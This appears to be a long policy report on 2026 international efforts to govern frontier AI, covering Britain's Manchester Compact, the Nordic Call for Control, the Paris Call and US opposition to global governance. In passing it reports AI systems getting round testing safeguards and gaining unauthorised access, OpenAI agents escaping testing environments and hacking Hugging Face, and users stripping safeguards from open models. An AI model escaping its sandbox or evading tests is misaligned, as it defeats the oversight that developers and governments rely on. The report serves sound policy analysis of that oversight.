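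Burnham also gave "control" a political meaning. He said in the statement from the UK Prime Minister's Office that AI's future "must be shaped by elected governments serving the public". Ahmed reported that in New York Burnham had called the frontier labs a "multiplier of risk". Even with perfect technical control of an AI system, people could have no say over the company that owns it, and Burnham wants to prevent that too.

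Burnham was careful not to sound hopeless. He told reporters in September that he did not want to become a "doom-monger", and told MPs in November that it was not "all doom", according to Stanciuc and The Straits Times. Sunak had also said he did not want to be alarmist. But Sunak placed loss of control among the "most unlikely" cases, whereas Burnham said the world was approaching it.

The incident that made the subject immediate for MPs involved misuse of AI rather than loss of control. Days earlier, a cyber attack had forced services at the Department for Work and Pensions offline, and Burnham said that AI tools seemed to have enabled it. He added that there had been more AI-assisted attacks in November than in the previous six months combined. Such attacks are good evidence that AI is already causing serious trouble, and a reason to spend money on cyber defence, but they provide little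 evidence about whether a self-improving system would escape control.

### What Burnham is asking for

The proposed agreement is the Manchester Compact, named after the city that will host the G20 leaders in November 2027. Burnham wants it to rest on four guardrails:

1. **Control.** AI does what people want, and people can tell when it is going wrong and step in.
2. **Transparency.** Developers are open about what they know and quick to report incidents, so that governments and the public learn of the risks.
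3. **Independent checks.** Outside experts can check that developers are managing those risks.
4. **Public benefit.** Developers build AI for purposes such as science and medicine and keep it away from "bad actors".

The first guardrail is the most demanding because it requires an aligned system, a way to detect faults and a working means of intervention. AISI has warned that current techniques may not provide these for much more capable models, so a government could sincerely agree to the guardrail and be unable to deliver it. The second and third are more practical, because a company can already report an incident or admit an inspector. The fourth addresses misuse and promises benefits, perhaps to attract the G20 members that care more about growth than extinction.

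Burnham has not said what should happen if a developer cannot meet the first guardrail. The published principles contain no capability threshold, no deadline and no duty to stop. This leaves room for negotiation but also leaves the hardest question open, because "humans must always retain control" is harder to accept when it means switching off a valuable model.

AISI is due to publish details of new international standards, for discussion, before the next G20 meeting in Miami. The timetable is short because, as Burnham conceded, the world could not wait for the leaders' summit in November 2027. Narayan had announced a first step in October, an initial view of the areas where the institute most wants progress on technical standards. Working through standards has an advantage for Britain, because specialists can often agree on how to test a model even when their governments cannot agree on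 how worried to be.

He is also opening AISI's "capabilities and expertise" to other countries, and has offered developers independent evaluation of their models. The offer to other countries could be the most useful item on the list for a government without its own testers. It returns to something like Sunak's original promise, after the UK spoke more narrowly of allies in 2025. But a country that relies on British testers has to trust British judgement, including on which results to keep secret.

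Burnham will chair a new Cabinet committee charged with unlocking AI's opportunities as well as managing it safely. The Budget provided £500 million, on top of £200 million at the last Spending Review. This is far more than Sunak's £100 million, but the new money has to cover AI-powered cyber defences and protection for schools, hospitals and councils as well as frontier testing, and Burnham's office gave no breakdown. Work aimed directly at control has cost less so far. A minister told the House of Lords in January 2026 that the Alignment Project, a consortium that funds such research, was distributing £15 million (Parallel Parliament, *Superintelligent AI*, 2026).

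### Whether the superpowers want a broker

Britain can act as a broker only if both sides are willing. Hours before Burnham spoke at the UN, Donald Trump told the same assembly that he would resist attempts to rein in what he called "super intelligence". Ahmed mentions reports that the White House has warned G20 members to keep their "hands off" new global regulation. In *How the UK should push for safer AI* (2026), Chatham House, a London think tank, argues that Britain can use its presidency to lead on guardrails but needs the support of both the United States and China.

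The closeness to Washington that gives Burnham a hearing there may count against him in Beijing. Stan (2026) reports in *'Rise to this moment'* that his UN visit also brought news of an AI defence partnership with the United States. Chinese officials could reasonably ask how a country building AI defences with one superpower can be neutral between the two. Britain might still be useful by drafting text for both sides to amend, which requires less trust than refereeing.

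Burnham's timeline is also in doubt. Barker (2026) suggests in *What can Andy Burnham actually do about AI risks?* that it "could shift dramatically", judging by his first four months in office.

### World rules without a British law

Britain is asking other countries for rules it has not written for itself. It has no statute on frontier AI, so developers in Britain would follow most of the four guardrails voluntarily.

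Sunak defended this in 2023 by citing a general presumption in favour of innovation and doubting that anyone could write "laws that make sense for something we don't yet fully understand". The second reason is weaker now that AISI has studied these models for three years, but it still partly holds because AISI's directors describe themselves as "highly uncertain" about where the technology is heading.

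Britain was at one point preparing a bill to regulate frontier AI. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *International Governance through Domestic Law in the Forthcoming UK Frontier AI Bill* drew on a meeting of experts who urged Britain to act at once to secure a leading position. They reasoned that a British law would need an international scope from the start because developers and their models are spread across borders. On this view, Britain can pursue international rules through domestic law.

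A parliamentary committee called for a dedicated AI bill in September 2026. Narayan did not rule this out in October, when he said the government would "legislate wherever necessary". Burnham has since indicated that international principles should come first, as Business Quarter reported in *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026).

The government has a decent case for seeking international agreement before legislating. Companies based elsewhere build most frontier models, and some developers release theirs openly, so, as Narayan put it, Britain cannot be "an isolated island". A law passed now might also clash with whatever the G20 agrees, and Parliament would then have to amend it.

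The case against waiting is stronger, at least on preparing a bill. The Manchester Compact would presumably be a political promise, like the summit declarations, so Britain would need a law anyway to make it bind companies. Drafting that law alongside the negotiations would take little extra work and would show other governments what the guardrails mean in practice. Waiting for the leaders' summit would mean about another year without a bill, at a time Burnham himself calls urgent.

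Narayan praised the factory inspectorate of 1833 because earlier laws protecting child workers had achieved little without a state able to enforce them. The inspectorate began with four inspectors for thousands of mills. Britain has since built an equivalent for AI, but it depends on the companies' cooperation and has no frontier AI law to enforce.

The government is more willing to legislate on cyber attacks. Its Cyber Security and Resilience Bill would require essential services such as health, energy and water, as well as data centres and managed IT providers, to report serious attacks within 24 hours. In his second guardrail, Burnham asks AI developers for similarly quick reports when their own systems go wrong, but he has not proposed a British law that would require them.

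## Europe, Canada and their partners: common rules and a possible international body

A loose group of European and mostly middle-sized states has already published its own requests, while Britain prepares rules that it hopes both superpowers will accept. Norway and Finland launched the Call for Control on 21 September 2026, the day before Burnham offered Britain as a broker at the UN. Seven weeks later Emmanuel Macron, the French president, brought together governments and AI companies to sign the Paris Call. Five governments joined both calls from the start.

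### Why states without frontier companies want a say

Jonas Gahr Støre, the Norwegian prime minister, told the news agency NTB in mid-September that governments would have stepped in if three heads of arms companies had said they were losing control of what they made. The comparison was presumably to Dario Amodei, Sam Altman and Elon Musk, who had all recently warned about where AI was heading. Støre said he was in close contact with leaders abroad about a political response. Digi.no's *KI-advarsler har fått Støre til å ringe utlandet* (2026), which carried the interview, also quotes Evan Hubinger, who leads a research team at Anthropic and put the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade above 10%.

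The comparison works even if Støre does not know whether the warnings are right, because a manufacturer that doubts it can control its own product has given the authorities a reason to inspect it. But Norway cannot send inspectors into a laboratory in California as it can into a Norwegian arms factory.

Torgeir Micaelsen, Norway's minister for digitalisation, said that a few companies in a few countries lead frontier research, while the consequences are global (Aas and Revheim-Rafaelsen, 2026, *Støre med internasjonalt KI-initiativ*). The signatories of the Paris Call agree that no state, company or international organisation can manage all the risks alone. The coalition bases its claim to a say on these arguments. A model could harm people in Oslo or Nairobi even if their governments had no part in testing or approving it. The coalition asks for common standards, access to evaluations and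 a place to meet, but not for a veto over other countries' models.

Some of its members are also motivated by their dependence on foreign suppliers. Norway will make frontier AI safety its main priority when it chairs Nordic-Baltic digital cooperation in 2027. At the meeting where Micaelsen announced this, the region's ministers also adopted a statement on digital sovereignty and their heavy reliance on a few providers, according to Nordic Defence Sector's *Norway to put frontier AI safety first as Nordic digital chair* (2026). Ministers can want rules for AI suppliers because they fear losing control of the technology or because they fear losing access to it.

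### The wording of the Call for Control

The Call for Control is a one-page document whose signatories base their concern mainly on recent events. They write that capable AI systems have got round testing safeguards, exploited vulnerabilities and gained unauthorised access to real-world systems. They add that leading scientists and executives fear development could outpace the ability to manage the risks.

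They describe the danger as "serious risks to safety and security", with the condition "if not appropriately managed". They do not mention extinction, existential risk or catastrophe, and give no probability. Their central principle, that AI "must remain under human direction, oversight and control", has no such condition.

On the day of the launch, the President of the Republic of Finland's *Presidentti Stubb ja Norjan pääministeri* (2026) cited the UN secretary-general's view that uncontrolled AI is one of three existential risks now facing humanity, along with the climate and inequality crises. It also described the first request as a way to ensure that AI development does not threaten humanity's own development. Neither of these stronger statements is in the joint text, whose wording 22 leaders had to accept.

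The milder wording also has a practical advantage, because a leader who finds talk of extinction fanciful can still object to an AI system breaking into computers. But it leaves the Call without a clear account of the worst outcome, and so without an obvious reason for a new international institution, since governments do not usually create one to deal with computer break-ins.

The signatories do not ask anyone to slow down, although Støre came close in his own comments, saying that development of the most advanced models must go at a pace that lets people keep control. Alexander Stubb, the Finnish president, described three options and chose cooperation. The other two were competing and withdrawing according to the Finnish announcement, but competing and slowing development according to the Norwegian report by Aas and Revheim-Rafaelsen.

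### Three requests to three groups

The leaders want companies to adopt transparent safety protocols that include "mandatory pre-deployment testing" and independent evaluation. They also want evaluators to have enough access to assess the risks. A tester who can only type questions into the finished product may miss a good deal. Making testing mandatory takes a law, since a company can only promise to test its models. The signatories could pass such laws in their own countries, but they do not promise to here. Testing before deployment may also come too late, since a company may use a powerful model in its own research for months before releasing it.

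The leaders' second request is that governments and regional organisations coordinate common standards, share reports of serious safety incidents, and make sure that countries in every region have access to scientific capacity, expertise and evaluations they can trust. The request for access probably helped to bring in countries such as Kenya and South Africa, since a government gains little from a meeting about dangerous models if it has to rely on others to tell it what the models can do.

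The leaders' third request is their most ambitious but also their most cautiously worded. They ask UN members to build on existing mechanisms and "explore creating an international institution" with three functions.

The institution would first set standards, for example by defining which tests a developer must run and how to report the results. Second, it would "enable verification", meaning that one party could check whether another is following the standards. That wording would let the institution employ its own inspectors or only approve methods for national testers to use. Third, it would bring states together when a model crosses a capability threshold. For example, if the threshold were the ability to carry out most AI research without human help, governments would meet once a model passed the agreed test for it.

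The leaders do not say who would choose the thresholds, who would decide that a model had crossed one, or what the assembled states could then do. As they describe it, the institution could call a meeting but could not stop a training run. It would also work only if the first request were met, because nobody can report that a model has crossed a threshold unless somebody with enough access has tested it. The Seoul ministers promised to agree on thresholds and did not, which is a bad sign, although a permanent staff might have more success than ministers who met once or twice a year.

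Even people close to the initiative have described the institution differently. Speaking in Finnish, Stubb urged UN members to act so that there are bodies to follow how standards are verified, which is firmer than asking them to explore the idea. In an NTB summary that Aas and Revheim-Rafaelsen reproduce, the institution summons the states that cross the limits. In the English text, it convenes states when thresholds "are crossed", most likely by a company's model, without accusing any state. Washington and Beijing would surely see a large difference between being invited to discuss a model and being summoned to account for one.

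### What the Paris Call adds

On 9 November Macron hosted about fifty leaders, executives and researchers at the Élysée Palace and by video. The text they produced is longer than the Call for Control and describes the danger more precisely. Besides misuse, it lists "risks arising from growing autonomy or model misalignment, including loss of control". Heads of government signed this text themselves, whereas at Seoul leaders had left that kind of detail to their ministers.

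The full version in the Dutch government's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) contains three commitments. Under the first, governments, researchers and developers will build a common framework for evaluating frontier models and managing their risks. They agree to publish the non-sensitive results in a standard format and to create a public repository, which could hold testing protocols, benchmarks and stress-test results. They also see a role for the international network of testing institutes.

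Under the second commitment, on responsibility, developers promise to disclose their models' capabilities, limitations and known risks, and to have a way to shut a model down, "including during training and internal use". This goes further than the Call for Control, which asked only for testing before release. Governments recognise a need for laws that settle who is liable for large-scale damage, including damage in another country.

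Under the third, the signatories will share information and develop early warning systems. They want to classify incidents the same way and report serious ones quickly, including "AI control incidents" and early signs of serious harm. Governments commit to confidential channels for whistleblowers, including employees of AI companies.

Signatories of the Paris Call "commit" to disclosure, shutdown mechanisms and whistleblower channels, but they only "recognize the value" of improving existing incident reporting and will explore whether a cooperation mechanism would help. That mechanism is the closest the Paris Call comes to a new international body, and it would be far smaller than the institution Norway and Finland proposed.

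Even the shutdown promise covers only operations within the developer's control. A developer loses that control once it releases a model's weights, the numbers that determine how the model behaves, for anyone to download. People can then alter the model to remove its safeguards, a practice the signatories call "abliteration". Developers "acknowledge" this risk but promise nothing specific about it. They also do not say what would oblige them to shut a system down, so a company could keep its promise without ever agreeing with anyone on when to do so.

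In the Dutch version and in the Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026), participants want immediate results in transparency, incident reporting, risk management "and verification". The copy published by the Prime Minister of Canada omits the word "verification", though this may be only a late edit. None of the three commitments includes a way for one state to check on another.

### Companies as signatories

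In Paris, companies signed the same document as six governments and four civil society organisations, including Yoshua Bengio's LawZero. At Seoul, companies had made their promises in a separate document. The Canadian list of signatories has ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, Synthesia and Black Forest Labs. The Dutch list has nine because it omits the Japanese developer Sakana AI.

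France gained promises directly from American companies. Their own government did not sign, although Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, took part in the discussions, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call*. Google, Meta and China did not sign either. A promise from Anthropic or OpenAI about training and internal use is useful because outsiders otherwise learn little about what happens inside a laboratory before a release.

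The drawback is that companies had to accept the wording as well. Developers agree to support independent evaluation "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk", and again "as appropriate and consistent with existing practices and arrangements". A company that already lets in a few testers could fairly read this as permission to carry on as before. There is no public record of who asked for the qualifications, and some governments may have wanted them too.

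Because governments and companies signed the same text, it also blurs the difference between making rules and following them. The signatories "commit to ensure strict compliance" with safety standards set or recognised by national authorities. A government ensures compliance by enforcing a standard and a company by obeying it, but the commitment does not distinguish between the two. If a country has no such standard, the commitment requires nothing of either.

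### Who has signed, and who has not

The Call for Control opened with 22 names from 20 countries and the European Commission. Two were from Finland, its president and its prime minister. Bahrain, Türkiye and the United Arab Emirates joined through their foreign ministers, and the other countries through a president, prime minister or chancellor. Stanciuc (2026), in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*, reported that the number of countries had risen to 21 by the next day and that the major AI powers still missing were the United States, China, Britain, France, Japan and India. The statement remains open to other leaders.

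Japan, Sierra Leone and Britain had joined the first six governments in the Paris Call by the time the Dutch government published its list on 10 November.

| Lists | Governments |
|---|---|
| Both the Call for Control at its launch and the Paris Call | Bahrain, Canada, Finland, the Netherlands, Norway |
| The Call for Control at its launch, but not the Paris Call | Australia, Denmark, Estonia, Germany, Iceland, Ireland, Kazakhstan, Kenya, Latvia, Moldova, Singapore, South Africa, Spain, Türkiye, the United Arab Emirates and the European Commission |
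| The Paris Call, but not the Call for Control at its launch | France, Japan, Sierra Leone, the United Kingdom |
| Major AI powers on neither list | China, India, the United States |

Three of the six powers missing in September signed the Paris Call in November, which cites the Call for Control as one of its foundations. Their earlier absence is therefore weak evidence that they rejected the Call for Control's aims. France and Britain each had their own plan to promote, and the Paris Call may have been easier to sign because it does not require governments to support a new UN institution.

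The split within Europe is awkward for a coalition that wants common rules. Germany and the Commission signed one text and France signed the other. Norway, Finland, the Netherlands and Canada signed both, and Canada is the only G7 country to have done so. Canada also has a frontier industry of its own, and one of its developers, Cohere, signed the Paris Call alongside the government.

### How the Commission and France changed their language

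In September 2023 Ursula von der Leyen quoted the extinction warning and proposed a scientific panel. Three years later she signed a statement that referred only to "serious risks" but made a more demanding request, for an institution that could set standards and enable verification. The milder wording may only reflect the fact that the statement was joint, but it suggests that the Commission no longer needs the extinction warning to justify international action. The Commission also had the AI Act by then and could cite that instead.

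In between, the Commission had talked a good deal about investment. During the Paris summit in February 2025, the EU presented a €200 billion plan for AI, with €150 billion to come from large corporations, according to The Brussels Times' *Paris Summit*.

France changed more visibly. Macron chaired that summit with the Indian prime minister, Narendra Modi. Participants called for reflection on safety together with sustainable development, innovation, human rights and gender equality, according to a passage quoted in Radio Romania International's *Joint Statement on Artificial Intelligence* (2025). Macron spoke of the need for "rules" and a "framework of trust", but he also announced €109 billion of private investment in France. *We Need to Avert an AI Safety Winter*, from the London defence think tank RUSI, called the summit "a setback for global AI risk management" and warned that an international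 investment race would probably increase the risks.

In May 2026, under France's presidency, the G7 digital ministers still opened their declaration with innovation and prosperity. That September, AI executives issued their warnings and the UN Security Council held a meeting on AI, which the Paris signatories cite as part of their groundwork. In November, Macron spoke of "real risks to our collective security". The events of the summer and autumn probably influenced him more than any argument about extinction, since such arguments had been available since 2023.

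The Paris signatories still begin with AI's economic, scientific and social benefits, and describe their ambition as laying "the necessary foundations for safe adoption". They want independent evaluation partly because it would build trust and so encourage more people to use AI. Macron also presented trust as a condition for growth in 2025, but he now names loss of control as one of the things that could destroy that trust.

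The clearer language lost some signatories. China and India are both on the list of 58 countries that the Prime Minister of Canada (2025) published after the first Paris summit, but neither has signed the Paris Call. Britain refused the 2025 statement but accepted the 2026 one, which covers cyber attacks and weapons.

### Promises without limits

CeSIA, a French AI safety group, said that the Paris Call is too weak, and Stanciuc notes that it contains no shared risk limits. Such a limit might bar signatories from training or releasing a model above a set level of dangerous ability without proven safeguards. Without one, evaluators could publish an alarming result in the agreed format and the developer could go ahead anyway. The same objection applies to the Call for Control, whose signatories mention thresholds but attach no consequence to them beyond a meeting.

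The Future of Life Institute, a think tank that campaigns against extreme risks from AI, wanted the Call for Control to go further. In *We must pressure AI companies*, Brakel (2026) welcomed the leaders' recognition that companies cannot manage the risks alone and called the proposed institution one of several "excellent first steps". But he asked for binding oversight and for pressure on companies to immediately limit recursive self-improvement until research has made it safe. Neither call mentions recursive self-improvement. He also wanted countries to invest in hardware that could help verify a future deal between China and the United States.

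He also warned governments against giving AI companies a "liability shield". The Paris signatories have since left open whether companies should get one. They want liability laws that protect the people affected and give companies "legal certainty for their economic development". Either making developers pay for all the damage they cause or capping what they pay would provide that certainty.

Micaelsen faced a version of the criticism on the day Norway launched its initiative, when a presenter for the Norwegian broadcaster NRK asked him what a call would change. He conceded that the question was fair, then said that Norway had little choice but to use every diplomatic, political and cooperative means it had, and that AI needed stronger regulation.

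His answer is reasonable for Norway alone, which has no authority over a company in San Francisco. It is less convincing for the coalition. Together its members are a large market, and they could set conditions for models sold there, as the EU has begun to do with the AI Act. But they cannot control a model that a company trains abroad and keeps for its own use unless the company or its government cooperates. The Paris promise on internal use may therefore matter more than it seems to, provided somebody can check that it is kept.

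Some members are building the capacity to test advanced AI systems. Canada's renewed partnership with Britain, which the Cabinet Office announced in October, includes plans to explore staff exchanges between the two countries' testing institutes. On 12 November, three days after the Paris meeting, Micaelsen and Kanishka Narayan signed a statement in Oslo on closer work between Britain's AI Security Institute and AI Norway. The two bodies are to share good practice in testing and knowledge of what advanced systems can do. According to the Cabinet Office's *United Kingdom-Norway Joint Statement of intent on Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the ministers will also look for ways to develop AI for defence together. The statement creates no obligations under international or domestic law.

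## The United States: national leadership and no global governance

Norway and its partners need the American government's help to carry out their plans, but it rejects the kind of international institution they want. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, had already said at the New Delhi summit in February 2026, "We totally reject global governance of AI." The official text, *Remarks by Director Michael Kratsios at the India AI Impact Summit* (2026), is the administration's fullest account of its reasons for this position.

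### Why the administration prefers a lead to a treaty

Donald Trump worries most about losing the AI race to China. On this view, somebody will build the most powerful systems whatever diplomats agree to, so a pause would hold back the countries that complied and give the lead to one that didn't. Kratsios told the UN Security Council in September 2025 that improper use of AI could erode deterrence and "reinforce systems of political control and social engineering". He names no country in the automatic transcript in the United Nations' *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security* (2025), but China was the obvious candidate.

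Kratsios also objects to central control itself. An international body that could decide who may train a frontier model would be a target for capture, and whoever captured it could stop everyone else's work. He told the Council that overregulation encourages centralisation and increases the danger that people will use AI for "tyranny and conquest". The administration complained in its July 2025 strategy, the AI Action Plan, that Chinese companies had already influenced some international efforts in order to shape standards for facial recognition and surveillance (quoted in Nextgov/FCW's *US opposes global AI standards but sees value coordinating on ‘real-world harms’*, 2026). Yoshua Bengio, who briefed the same Council meeting, also feared concentrated power, but he expected the companies and countries with the strongest AI to hold it, while Kratsios was more worried about the regulators.

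Kratsios also argued against delay by comparing AI with nuclear power, which he described as a foundation for abundance that the world left unused for decades. A few months later, the French foreign minister, Jean-Noël Barrot, drew the opposite lesson. He said that countries must regulate AI as they once regulated the atom, partly to make the most of it (ABC News, *Tech leaders to UN*, 2026). Both views have some historical support. Fear slowed the construction of reactors in many countries, but international inspections made it easier to sell reactors abroad without alarming the buyers' neighbours.

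Kratsios argued that poorer countries would lose most from delay. He said that a focus on "speculative risks" protects established companies and shuts developing countries out of the AI economy. These countries were already falling behind in adopting the technology, and he thought they would gain more from American products than from a seat on a committee.

The case for national leadership is a strong argument against a treaty that China might ignore, but a much weaker response to loss of control, because an American lead does not protect anyone from an American system that its developers cannot stop. The case therefore depends on judging that companies will keep their models under control, or at least that the chance of failure is too small to justify slowing down. The administration has not published an estimate of that chance.

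### From Biden's order to the AI Action Plan

The US government took a different position in 2023. Two days before the Bletchley summit, Joe Biden signed Executive Order 14110, which required developers of the most powerful models to report their training and share safety test results with the government. His administration set up an AI safety institute, led the first UN General Assembly resolution on AI and convened a Security Council meeting on AI in December 2024. In a statement at that meeting, *AI presents significant opportunities to support international peace and security*, the British diplomat Kariuki thanked the United States for its leadership in AI governance.

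Antony Blinken, Biden's secretary of state, told the Council that AI was helping scientists find new medicines. He also warned that hackers could use it to make attacks more destructive and that repressive governments were already using it to target journalists, according to VOA's *Ensuring Artificial Intelligence Remains a Force for Good*. A Trump official could have said most of this, and the Biden administration also wanted American leadership. Its "diffusion framework" tightly restricted exports of AI technology, and Kratsios complained that it put partners such as India in a second tier. But Biden's officials thought international rules could support that leadership, while Trump's officials regard such rules as a threat to it.

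Trump revoked Biden's order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. Three days later he signed Executive Order 14179, "Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence", the first in a series that Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models* describes. Companies no longer had to report to the government, but the Commerce Department kept the testing institute and renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, xAI and Microsoft have voluntarily submitted models to it.

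In Paris that February, JD Vance told the summit that he had come to talk about AI opportunity, not AI safety. He also warned that when a large company asks for safety rules, governments should check whether the rules would help the public or the company. His suspicion is reasonable, since OpenAI can afford lawyers and testers that a start-up cannot, but it is a weaker objection to rules that would apply only to the few companies at the frontier.

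The AI Action Plan followed in July, with three pillars: innovation, infrastructure, and international diplomacy and security. It supports work among "likeminded nations", but says too many international efforts have promoted burdensome regulation or vague codes of conduct at odds with American values.

### Kratsios and Trump at the UN

At the Security Council in 2025, Kratsios listed "so-called existential risk" alongside social equity and "climate catastrophism" as ideological fixations that endangered progress. Treating the risk as a political cause meant he did not need to discuss the evidence for it. In New Delhi five months later, he used the milder phrase "speculative risks".

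By September 2026 the subject was harder to dismiss. Just as the General Assembly opened, the UN's scientific panel described how a swarm of OpenAI's agents had broken out of their testing environments in July and hacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models. The Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026) reports that 128 of the 194 statements that week mentioned AI, compared with five in 2022.

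In a speech on 22 September, Trump rejected a "globalist scheme" to rein in AI and promised that the United States would win the race to superintelligence (Revell, 2026, *Trump rebrands AI, rejects 'globalist scheme' to control tech*). He compared the warnings of AI safety advocates with warnings about climate change (The New Indian Express, 2026, *Trump renames artificial intelligence as 'super intelligence', rejects international regulation of AI*). Climate scientists firmly agree that people are causing climate change, so many of the governments present would have taken the comparison as a reason to take the AI warnings seriously.

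Trump also announced that American government documents would from now on call AI "super intelligence" (Stan (2026), in *Trump renames AI 'super intelligence' at the UN*). Researchers normally reserve that term for systems that far exceed human abilities. If American officials use it for all AI, they lose a convenient name for the systems that worry other governments most, and they may mistake a proposal to control superintelligence for a proposal to control all AI.

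Kratsios spoke in the Security Council the next day. He again rejected any global system for controlling the technology, and said that international dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". But he responded to worries about control without calling them an ideology, and said that the United States was taking steps to keep its progress safe and responsible. According to Anadolu Ajansı's *ABD'li yetkili, "süper yapay zekaya" yönelik küresel kontrol mekanizmasına karşı olduklarını belirtti*, he also argued that the American people's representatives would make laws for Americans, and that other countries should do the same for their own people.

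This may be his best argument, because voters can remove a legislature but not an international agency. Its weakness is that Congress also controls what American companies may build, and people in other countries who might suffer from a failure cannot vote for its members.

Gold (2026), in *White House is isolated in brushing off AI safety*, contrasted Trump's call to leave AI "exactly where it is" even with the position of China's leader, Xi Jinping. Trump is isolated in dismissing the danger, but less so in opposing binding rules, which few governments have accepted so far. In 2025, Russia objected to the Security Council as a venue, saying that AI in general did not clearly fall within the Council's mandate and that Western states had too many of the seats.

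### Which dangers the administration accepts

Cyber attacks are the danger the administration takes most seriously in practice. Trump's executive order of 2 June 2026 says that the abilities of advanced models "introduce new national security considerations" (quoted in DLA Piper, *“Promoting Advanced AI Innovation and Security” Executive Order*, 2026). That week Jacob Helberg, the under secretary of state for economic affairs, also named threats to physical infrastructure and deepfakes. He called these "real-world harms", presumably to distinguish them from speculative ones.

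The AI Action Plan also covers biological weapons. It recommends that federally funded laboratories buy synthetic DNA only from suppliers that screen their customers, and that the government test frontier models for weapons risks. It acknowledges that developers often cannot explain why a model produced a particular answer, which makes AI hard to trust in defence work where lives are at stake, so it calls for research into how models work and how to control them. People who fear losing control of AI would fund much the same research, so the administration's practical agenda overlaps with its critics' more than the speeches suggest.

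Kratsios also accepts some regulation. In New Delhi he said that public trust required frameworks to safeguard the public interest, and that the administration wanted Congress to protect children, creators and workers. He prefers rules for particular uses and industries, which build on existing law. Under this approach, a bank regulator can check how a bank uses AI, but no regulator has an obvious duty to examine a general-purpose model before anyone has chosen a use for it. A developer might first lose control of a model at that stage.

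### Testing by invitation

The June order partly fills that gap. It combines better cyber defences for federal systems and critical infrastructure, a voluntary process for reviewing frontier models, and an instruction to the attorney general to prioritise enforcing existing law against AI-assisted crime (Latham & Watkins' *President Trump Signs Executive Order Establishing AI Cybersecurity and Frontier Model Framework* (2026)). The review works roughly as follows:

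1. Federal agencies develop a classified process for measuring a model's cyber abilities. Morrison Foerster's *Trump Issues Executive Order Seeking to Promote Collaboration with AI Developers* (2026) gives the deadline as 1 August.
2. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which handles electronic intelligence, consults other officials and decides which models qualify.
3. A developer that agrees to take part gives the government early access for up to 30 days.
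4. The developer then releases the model to other "trusted partners", such as operators of critical infrastructure, and later to the public.

Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) called the order a marked change from Trump's largely hands-off approach, while Insurance Journal's *Trump Takes Hands-Off Approach to AI Cybersecurity in New Order* (2026) described the approach as still hands-off and noted that the order gave no specifics on safety testing. Both are partly right, because the government will now look at frontier models before their public release, but the order expressly creates no licence or permit, and companies can decline.

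Trump had been due to sign a broader version on 21 May. According to Mitchell's *Trump Signs Scaled-Back Executive Order on Preventing AI Cyber Threats* (2026), he postponed it because he disliked "certain aspects", reportedly after calls from David Sacks, his former AI adviser, and other technology leaders. PBS News' *Trump signs executive order that allows voluntary federal vetting* (2026) says he feared the order would dull America's technological edge. The episode weakens the argument that international bodies are especially easy for industry to capture, since people close to the industry apparently helped weaken a national measure within two weeks.

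The July incident exposed another limit, because OpenAI's agents escaped during testing and a review shortly before public release could easily have come too late to prevent it. An official said in August that the review framework was final, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says* (2026), but the White House had still not published it in September (CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026)). Keeping cyber tests secret makes sense because attackers could learn from them, but it is harder to see why the rules for taking part should also be secret. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) argues that people should not have to accept AI's high-stakes results on "institutional faith" without evidence they can verify.

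On 29 September, a week after Trump's UN speech, the White House unveiled another executive order, this one on "super intelligence", and an accord with the industry. Robles (2026) reported in *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord* that Vance presented them as proof that the administration would rather work with AI companies than regulate them. In December six companies promised the White House that they would hire outside safety auditors. The summer's incidents do seem to have changed policy, since a government that simply wanted to leave AI alone would not have asked for audits. But the new measures, like the old ones, depend mainly on the companies agreeing to them.

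The testing centre is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), and in November its officials were facing requests to report informally to a White House office, according to PBS News' *AP sources* (2026). Such reporting could get an alarming result to the president quickly, but it could also put pressure on testers to avoid embarrassing an administration that has staked so much on American AI. Which of these happens matters to other governments because Washington wants them to rely on national testing instead of an international inspector.

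The US government can also compel a company to act. In June 2026 it ordered Anthropic to suspend two frontier models on national security grounds, so it keeps ordinary oversight voluntary by choice, not because it lacks the power to intervene.

### What Washington asks of other countries

The United States mainly asks other governments to buy American AI. Kratsios told the New Delhi summit that America's four largest AI companies planned to spend nearly $700 billion on infrastructure in 2026, and that more than three quarters of the billion people using leading American AI platforms lived abroad. He offered partners complete packages of chips, data centres and models, with loans and development funds to help pay for them. The Peace Corps would send technical volunteers through a new Tech Prosperity Corps, and a National Champions Initiative would bring local companies into the American system.

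Kratsios presented all this as a route to sovereignty. "They build it; it's yours," he said of American infrastructure. Helberg made a similar pitch in June, when he launched a Declaration on AI Opportunity at a summit in Washington. IANS's *US rejects global AI governance* (2026) reported that he told governments not to try to build every part of the technology themselves and to aim instead for "innovation sovereignty", meaning the ability to contribute to future breakthroughs.

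The suspension of Anthropic's models that month weakened this offer by showing that a country can own a data centre and still lose access to the model it runs there. Open models, which Kratsios also offered, avoid much of this problem because a country can keep its own copy, but nobody can recall one that turns out to be dangerous.

The second request concerns rivals. The AI Action Plan asks allies to match American export controls and not to sell what American companies are barred from selling. If allies make such sales, it recommends using trade rules and tariffs to make them comply. Trump repealed Biden's limits on exports to friendly countries while expecting those countries to help keep advanced chips from China. Coordinated export controls are also a form of international restraint on AI, but the US government decides who must accept them.

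Washington asks other governments to regulate lightly and to keep international talks from acquiring authority. Helberg told an audience in Brussels in April that European regulation was pushing American companies away and that Europe might need years to catch up as a result. In June he said the administration was "highly skeptical of supranational bodies in the business of governance", but was still discussing whether to coordinate with other countries on cyber attacks and similar threats. By October it had reached a narrow deal with China on AI incidents, so its objection to institutions with power over American companies does not extend to every agreement.

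### Dissent at home

The best-known American dissenters run the companies the administration wants to protect. Roytburg (2026), in *Trump calls AI oversight a 'globalist scheme'*, contrasted Trump's speech with Dario Amodei and Sam Altman's trip to the UN to ask for the oversight Trump had rejected. Amodei asked the Security Council for an agreement against letting AI build biological weapons, ways to verify what models can do, and common standards on testing, misuse and loss of control. Altman warned that "we could lose control of the future to AI".

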